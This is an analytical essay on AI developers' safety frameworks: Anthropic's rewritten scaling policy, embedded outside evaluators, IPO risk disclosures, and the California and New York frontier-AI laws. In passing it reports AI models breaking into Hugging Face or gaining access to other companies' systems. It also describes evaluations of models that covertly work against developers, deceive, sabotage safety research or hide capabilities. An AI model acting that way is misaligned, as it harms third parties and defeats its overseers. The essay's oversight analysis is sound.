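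Anthropic has had more trouble defining "highly capable", the term on which the first two promises in the appendix depend. It revised the definition in April and again in July. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if the effective scale of training normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold at double the speed. A model would not meet this second condition if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Rivals would find it at least as difficult to predict when Anthropic's promises will apply.

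### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic bases its argument for the change on the total risk from all developers. It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before any of them had triggered the old escape clause.

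Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite rather negatively at first, but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency, as it did. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

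They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only under narrow conditions. They think the company could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for models above a certain level. They add that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

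In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that people relied on Anthropic's old promises, and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other and coordinate. Neither he nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should have kept a bad promise just because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

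They also accuse Anthropic of going further than its old escape clause allowed. That clause applied once another developer had passed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz says the company is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless it has explicit commitments from others. This is slightly too strong, because Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead. But he is right that for less capable models, or when it lacks a clear lead, Anthropic no longer has to wait until a rival has passed a threshold or is about to.

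Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He rejects the suggestion that Anthropic can change its promises whenever it likes, because he had pushed for this change for about a year. He also considered keeping the old text until the company had to use its escape clause. He decided against this partly because he thought that if Anthropic abandoned its promise just when it became burdensome, rivals would conclude that anyone could do the same without consequences. He thought a revision made early and on principle would set a better example.

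He also doubts that a pause would have worked as a warning. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can no longer show that its models are safe but also cannot convince others that they are dangerous. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that its models posed a high risk. He thinks pausing in such a period would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

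Habryka's objection to the word "committed" matters more for coordination than the critics' other complaints. Thomas, the Anthropic employee, had written that version 3.0 "committed" the company to reporting on internal models. Habryka argued that Anthropic had just explained at length that its policy was open to revision, so nobody could now accuse its staff of breaking a commitment. He suggested "intending" instead. Outsiders who want to respond together to a breach need to agree that it was one, and Anthropic has made that agreement harder to reach for all its promises, including the new ones it probably means to keep.

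Habryka had also set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause. The market stood at about 0% in April 2026, when Mowshowitz wrote. This is close to a direct estimate of p, the chance that a developer will keep a costly promise, but Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise by then. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit his mistake if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at serious cost to itself.

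### How rivals might respond

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. By July, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this had begun. METR's comparison can't settle the matter, because it predates the rewrite by two months and uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Repeating the comparison would be a simple test. If Anthropic's retreat has spread, fewer than nine frameworks should now contain conditions for halting deployment, and fewer than eight should have them for halting development.

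Karnofsky would not see that as much of a loss. He does not believe any frontier developer would pause alone for long because of its framework, and he would like others to copy the new policy. He used to hope that companies would compete over the wording of their policies. Now he hopes that employees who take safety seriously will produce good Risk Reports at one company, and that outsiders will then press its rivals to match them. He admits that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report. How much pressure rivals feel will depend on how worried other people are about AI.

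Mowshowitz expects the opposite effect. He thinks that when a company with Anthropic's reputation endorses the logic of a race, it makes others less willing to accept sacrifices and encourages those who never wanted to. Both effects could occur together, since a rival could publish better reports while promising less.

### Which game the developers are playing

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful but a developer gains little by being careful alone. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, does not see the race as a coordination problem. He strongly doubts that it fits the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

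That reason does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing while the other pauses. There is no dilemma only if some rivals would refuse even a pause that bound everyone. The table adds such a rival to the two games from the earlier example, again with invented payoffs.

| What happens | Rival's payoff in a coordination problem | Rival's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff of a rival that prefers to race |
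|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Only the rival continues | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Both continue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Only the rival pauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would sign an enforceable agreement to pause, because it gets 4 when both developers pause and only 1 when both continue. A rival that prefers to race would refuse, because it gets 3 when both race and only 2 when both pause. Game theorists call this second case deadlock. Anthropic could not change that rival's mind with a promise or even an enforceable contract. Someone would have to change the payoffs, as a government could by restricting the rival's access to chips or customers.

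A company's preference for a joint pause may depend on whether it expects to win the race. Karnofsky points out that the leader in a race is often the most credible person to offer a draw. A developer that expects to lose has more reason to accept a joint pause, so Anthropic might make a pause more likely by staying ahead. But every competitor can reason the same way, and if they all do, the race speeds up.

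Supporters of a coordinated pause think the companies treat politics as more fixed than it is. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that public support for a pause depends partly on what developers tell people. He wants Amodei to say that a pause is possible and desirable, instead of dismissing the idea in his essays. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building stronger models and campaign for a pause, but he doesn't think its old policy should be the reason. If Anthropic stopped because of that policy, he says, it would look as if it had accidentally sabotaged itself and wanted to hold everyone else back.

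By contrast, the AI researcher known as davidad thinks voluntary slowdowns might have grown into an international agreement in 2024 but no longer can. He thinks racing is now the best course for most people alive, as well as for profits.

The two sides may have different rivals in mind. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes sense for a company in a coordination problem, and it could work between two such companies. But it requires strong evidence about every rival, so it would never take effect if even one preferred to race. The dispute is therefore partly about how many developers near the frontier would turn down a joint pause, which nobody has tested by offering them one.

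Karnofsky says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk models if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative, but he thinks a pause would require a different mechanism from an RSP. Anthropic proposes such a mechanism in its recommendations. Outside bodies would decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether their arguments are good enough, preferably under national laws that are consistent across countries. Until such laws exist, auditors and standards organisations could do some of this work on a voluntary basis.

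### Pledges to let outsiders in

Matching promises and joint pauses both require companies to know what their rivals do in private. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He called this the key step towards verifying any agreement on the pace of development and compared it to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. He pledged that Anthropic would do it whether or not others did. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on the company.

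Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). No matching clause required this. Altman may have agreed with Amodei, or he may have seen that OpenAI would look bad if it refused so soon after its models had broken into Hugging Face. His reply shows that one company's public promise can quickly lead a rival to make the same one. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would agree to pause, because delaying a model would hurt a company far more than accepting evaluators.

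Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for it directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

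Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic staff may tell them almost anything except information about users, legal matters and model architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in a few predefined categories.

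Gyges wrote before these terms came out, but most of the objections still apply. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take away any power METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The right to publish partly answers this criticism, because rivals, customers and officials could act on a damning report even though METR could not. But METR would have to be willing to write such a report about people its staff know socially.

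In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff, regardless of what their contracts allow.

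On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is studying misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is checking OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

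Apollo has published the most detailed terms, which makes its agreement the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, training data and records, for four agreed questions |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share almost everything | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and Apollo must involve it before a substantive talk with anyone else |
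| Publication | Anthropic can ask for redactions only in set categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has even shorter access, at six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

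Safety researchers quickly said that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

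Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did any of this voluntarily, and he thinks it chose credible partners. But he noticed that the company presented the programme as honouring the White House Accord, which calls only for independent assessment, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He takes this as a sign of retreat to the easier promise. OpenAI could use the Accord as a second commitment to measure itself against, much as Anthropic's employees had pointed critics of one promise towards another.

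Critics could make their case within days because anyone could test the promise of employee-like access. Employees can usually read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking permission, so an evaluator who cannot do either does not have employee-like access. OpenAI matched Anthropic's words within days and had a programme running about nine weeks later, but it gave evaluators narrower access.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives one reason to expect better evidence soon. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including any refusal by OpenAI to confirm a statement. Apollo plans two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. METR now works inside both companies, so it is even better placed to tell each of them, within the limits of confidentiality, whether the other is as careful as it claims.

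## What investors, customers and insurers do with the commitments

If METR found that a developer had neglected its safeguards, investors could refuse to fund the developer, customers could buy from someone else, and insurers could charge it more. A published framework gives them a way to compare companies and a list of questions to ask. It also puts claims on record that they may later be able to prove false, sometimes in court.

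There is little direct evidence that investors, customers and insurers use frameworks this way, and most of it concerns one company. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first company devoted mainly to frontier AI to list its shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it. Anthropic's became public on 26 October. It is 335 pages long, with 93 pages on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages on risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that its models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also says it may misjudge which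 capabilities to restrict, as IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports.

These warnings are weak evidence that investors asked about safety. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Warnings also make it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft filing in which Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear but predicted that "the market will reward it". The company also said in the draft that new models drive usage, and therefore revenue, and that frequent releases are inherent to staying at the frontier. It did not disclose what it spends on safety research, so investors cannot compare its spending with a rival's.

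In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45–64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the year to September. A long pause would reduce revenue but not these bills. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, enough to cover these bills alone for two or three years, so a pause would be very expensive but would not bankrupt it immediately. Rivals who know about the contracts have another reason to doubt that Anthropic would pause.

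Some analysts score how AI companies are run. Before Anthropic's S-1 filing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave the company 8.0 for governance and predicted a score between 5.5 and 8.5 once the details were public. The open questions included whether the founders would have control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. These questions are about who runs the company, but an analyst could score its capability thresholds in the same way.

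Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Trust can elect a majority of the board and that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Other shareholders could propose, for example, that the board report on whether Anthropic follows its framework, but the founders could outvote them.

A defeated proposal could still be useful because the vote count is public. If the founders voted against a proposal and it received 30% of all votes, about 60% of the remaining votes would have supported it. Every investor would then know how many others shared the concern, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did.

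### Valuations after a weakened promise

If investors mainly reward speed, a company should lose little by weakening a safety promise and may even gain. Anthropic's valuation rose before and after it gave up its promise to pause. The valuation figures come from NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

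| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Funding round | $61.5 billion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard | |
| 12 February 2026 | Funding round closes | $380 billion |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic announces a funding round | $965 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic sets the price of its shares | About $1.5 trillion |

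Anthropic's valuation grew by about 18% a month between March 2025 and February 2026, and by roughly 30% a month between February and May. Investors evidently did not desert the company, but they may not have been rewarding the weaker policy. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so investors would probably have paid much more in May than in February regardless of the policy.

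The February round closed 12 days before the policy changed, but its price may already have reflected the change. Employees could see drafts, and large investors may have heard about them. Comparing the February price with later ones may therefore not show the change's full effect.

It is also unknown whether OpenAI could have sought a higher valuation if its models had not broken into Hugging Face. The company was worth about $852 billion in May, two months before the breach. After the breach, it sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, and reportedly told investors that growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

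In early October, before Anthropic's listing, prospective buyers of its shares thought the company was worth up to $2 trillion. The Paypers reports that they lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Neither reason concerned safety, although the warnings about human extinction became public in the same weeks.

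Economists would normally test for a reaction with an event study, which compares a company's share return around an announcement with the return expected from the wider market's movement. Anthropic had no public share price when it withdrew its promise. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were publicly traded when they signed the White House commitments in July 2023, but frontier models were then a small part of their business, so even a strong reaction to the promises might not have been visible in their share prices. Anthropic's next change of policy will be easier to study now that its shares are traded. The effect would still have to be large to be detectable, because the shares fell 13% between the opening and the close of their first day while investors took quick profits.

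### Risks that share prices leave out

Investors also have little reason to distinguish between developers by their risk of causing human extinction. Mowshowitz points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares would perform the same as its bonds. Shares in its most careful rival would do no better, so an investor who thinks one developer is more likely to cause extinction cannot protect any money by investing in another.

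Investors have a financial reason to prevent smaller disasters, because they would survive to bear the losses. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Someone who owns shares in several developers therefore has a reason to want all of them to be careful, even if that slows each of them down. Shared thresholds would suit this investor better than a promise by one company that lets its competitors overtake it.

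Index funds, which buy every share in a market index, are the most obvious investors of this kind. They buy a company's shares because the index includes them, whatever the company's framework contains, and they cannot easily sell in protest. The research firm Intropic expects that by the end of 2026 index funds will have bought up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst quoted in the same article, thinks some other buyers bought because they did not want to miss a rare opportunity.

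### When a safety claim misleads investors

A false safety claim can cost a company money under US securities law. A company that sells shares is liable to the buyers if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, is false or misleading about something material. The buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over statements made elsewhere, such as in a speech or blog post, usually have to show that the company lied or was reckless.

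The Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson in 1988 that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. For an event that may never happen, judges weigh both its probability and its size. If a commitment has a 10% chance of forcing a developer to withdraw a model that earns half its revenue, the expected loss is 5% of revenue. Investors would probably want to know about that, but few would care that a round of tests finished three days late.

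Investors have already sued a coal mining company, Massey Energy, over its safety claims. Massey had told them that safety came first and had cited a low accident rate. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of its mines in 2010, shareholders alleged that the rate was false and that the company had concealed serious safety problems. A judge allowed the case to proceed, and it settled for $265 million. The settlement shows that investors can recover money when they have specific claims to challenge, though it did not establish that Massey had lied.

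Vaguer claims carry less legal risk for the company. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's published code of ethics. The judges treated the code as a statement of aspirations, not a promise that everyone would follow it. Federal law also protects many predictions and plans if the company adds meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering.

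A company's lawyers would therefore prefer "we aim to have these safeguards" to "we will not release the model without them", but the safer wording is less useful to rivals and customers.

Anthropic's rewrite fits this incentive. The company replaced a promise to pause with goals that it says are not hard commitments. Just over three months later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a planned share sale. The timing alone does not show that the planned sale caused the change, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave other reasons for it.

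The new policy may expose Anthropic to more lawsuits in one respect. The company's Risk Reports describe what its models can do and which safeguards are working now. An investor could prove such a statement false more easily than a forecast of how the company would behave at a future threshold.

Warnings don't always protect a company either. In 2021 an appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, whose reports had presented security failures as a possibility when Google had already found a flaw that exposed users' private data. AI developers could make the same mistake. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models might gain access to other companies' systems, and *Safer AI through more powerful models?* in The Business Times notes that Anthropic has said this already happens occasionally. Disclosing these incidents makes it harder for investors to claim that Anthropic hid them.

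### Customers

A large customer could do more with a framework than an ordinary investor. A bank that buys access to a model could require in the contract that the developer follow its own published policy, which would let the bank enforce a voluntary promise. The customer pressure on Anthropic that journalists have reported in 2026 was mostly to loosen its policies.

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when customers complained that two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, refused too many requests, the company responded by trying to relax some of the safeguards. This need not break any promise or make the models more dangerous, since a better filter can block fewer harmless questions and still stop the harmful ones. But customers notice when a model refuses a harmless question and don't see the attacks the filter prevents, so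 their complaints will tend to favour weaker safeguards.

Anthropic had also required business customers to let it store their data so that it could monitor how they used the models. It has since introduced a system, similar to one OpenAI had previewed, that is meant to allow monitoring without storing the data. If the new system works as well as the old one, customer pressure will have made the safeguard less burdensome for customers without weakening it.

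The US government, a far more powerful customer, punished Anthropic for keeping to its limits. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

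These limits govern what customers may do with a model and are separate from the capability thresholds in Anthropic's framework. The dispute still affects what developers can expect when they hold to a public position. Anthropic warns that other customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts because of it. A rival considering the same limits can see that the government took its business away from Anthropic, but also that Anthropic's total revenue kept growing quickly despite the loss of a very large customer.

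### Insurers

An insurer could charge careful developers lower premiums, or refuse to cover a company that had no framework. It could also make following the framework a condition of the policy, which might allow it to reject a claim after an accident if the developer had ignored its own thresholds. An investor gains if a risky launch succeeds, but an insurer earns the same premium however well the model sells, so it would have little to gain from accepting the risk.

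But an insurer can only charge the right premium if it can estimate how likely an accident is and how much it would cost. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not be able to either. IT Masters Mag reports that Anthropic also describes the market for AI-specific insurance as young and says it may not get some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all. If insurers exclude catastrophes, a developer gets no discount for preventing them, although insurers could still reward it for avoiding smaller accidents.

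This is Anthropic's account, written to warn shareholders about losses they might bear. Insurers' application forms would be better evidence. If insurers ask a developer for its capability thresholds and charge more when it has none, the developer's framework already affects its premium. If they ask only about revenue and past claims, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one of the same size.

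## How voluntary texts become rules that regulators and courts can use

An insurer can choose whether to ask about a developer's framework. Under a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its framework. New York will have a similar law from 1 January 2027. In other states, officials and injured people have to rely on laws against deception and negligence that long predate AI.

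### From company practice to statute

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024 after critics complained of heavy-handed mandates. A year later, legislators passed a narrower bill, SB 53, by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

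In the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators credited the major developers with having voluntarily made frameworks an "industry best practice", but said that not all developers report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. They therefore required every large company to follow a practice that some had adopted voluntarily. Anthropic supported the bill on the grounds that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did.

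OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, the company said the law should go further, Fortune (2026) reports. An expert told Fortune that the request might reflect a real wish to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon used it as one. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went beyond company practice. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* explains that it barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Legislators then replaced it with a text that follows SB 53 closely and repeats the finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. The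 new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not include the ban on deployment.

The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties. A first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. New York adopted California's revenue threshold for deciding which companies have the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer can now write one framework that satisfies both states. SB 53 seems to have been a focal point for legislators, much as the first RSP was for companies, but New York gave up its more demanding rule to match it.

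### What each law requires

Both states impose their main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so it can break the law either by having no framework or by not following the one it has. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these topics, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

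| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |
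| Special protection for staff who report problems | Yes | No |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed every two years |

New York also charges large developers for the cost of running the system. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can make further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That power could matter more than the differences in wording, because the office might be able to specify how much detail is enough without waiting for legislators.

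The European Union uses a voluntary text to fill in the detail of a binding law. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to write a framework, carry it out and share it with the EU's AI Office. Meta declined to sign the code, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show it.

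Falcon Rappaport & Berkman describe the European approach as much more stringent, and the penalties support that view. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the European Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $35 billion, as Anthropic had in the year to September 2026, the European maximum would be about $1.05 billion.

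A penalty that small barely changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by itself. If a company stood to gain $100 million by launching a month early, a $1 million penalty would remove only 1% of the gain, even if the company were sure to be penalized. The duty to comply may still have some force, because a judge could rule in a lawsuit on whether the company broke its word, and customers and investors could act on the ruling.

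### How a threshold changes when it enters the law

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP was in force when Newsom signed SB 53, and its weapons threshold has a close counterpart in the statute.

| | Anthropic's RSP, version 2.2 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing the same kinds of weapon, and could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
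| What the model's help is compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI model |
| Who sets the threshold | Anthropic | The developer |
| Safeguards at the threshold | ASL-3 | The developer describes its own |
| If safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | No rule |
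| Changing the text | Board approval, with publication before the change takes effect | Publication of a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days |

The legislators defined the harm more exactly than Anthropic had, by specifying a number of victims and a sum of money, but they left out the second half of the if-then commitment. The law requires a developer to explain how it applies safeguards, but not to use any particular safeguard or to stop if it has none. A developer that continues without safeguards breaks the law only if its own framework promises a pause.

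A company that makes demanding promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones, but it can reduce that risk by amending its framework. California requires less notice of a change than Anthropic's own policy did, so a developer could weaken a threshold, release a model and explain the change up to 30 days later.

### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its duties under that law and others. Anthropic described the RSP as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law or differ from it. In the current RSP, Anthropic still says it will address legal requirements in separate documents where they exceed or differ from what the policy covers.

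The attorney general would presumably judge Anthropic by the compliance framework. If so, promises that exist only in the RSP, such as delaying a highly capable model when Anthropic has a clear lead, would still be unenforceable under this duty. A court could disagree, because the RSP fits SB 53's broad definition of a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

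The RSP is partly subject to the law in any case. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic wrongly claimed in a Risk Report that a safeguard was working, it could face a penalty unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework lets Anthropic set itself difficult goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. It can also preserve a commitment that the voluntary policy drops. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, but the compliance framework it had published a few weeks earlier covered both. But employees and officials now have two texts to check, and an employee who objects that a launch breaks "the policy"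 may be thinking of the wrong one.

Anthropic said in the announcement that SB 53 would ensure that developers could not abandon such commitments "quietly". But even if Anthropic's own promise to pause had been in its compliance framework, the company could have lawfully dropped it by publishing the new text with its reasons.

### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law within six weeks of the law taking effect (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not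 appear to have put these safeguards in place before it released the model.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

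The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show this, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test and relies on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project cannot seek the penalty because SB 53 allows only the attorney general to do so. There is still no public sign of a penalty or a lawsuit over the release.

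OpenAI interpreted its own text in its own favour, as xAI and Google did in the earlier arguments over their models. Before SB 53, nobody could take such an argument further, but now the attorney general can ask a judge what the framework requires. OpenAI might be liable even if it sincerely believed its interpretation, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework. Nolan reports that the penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

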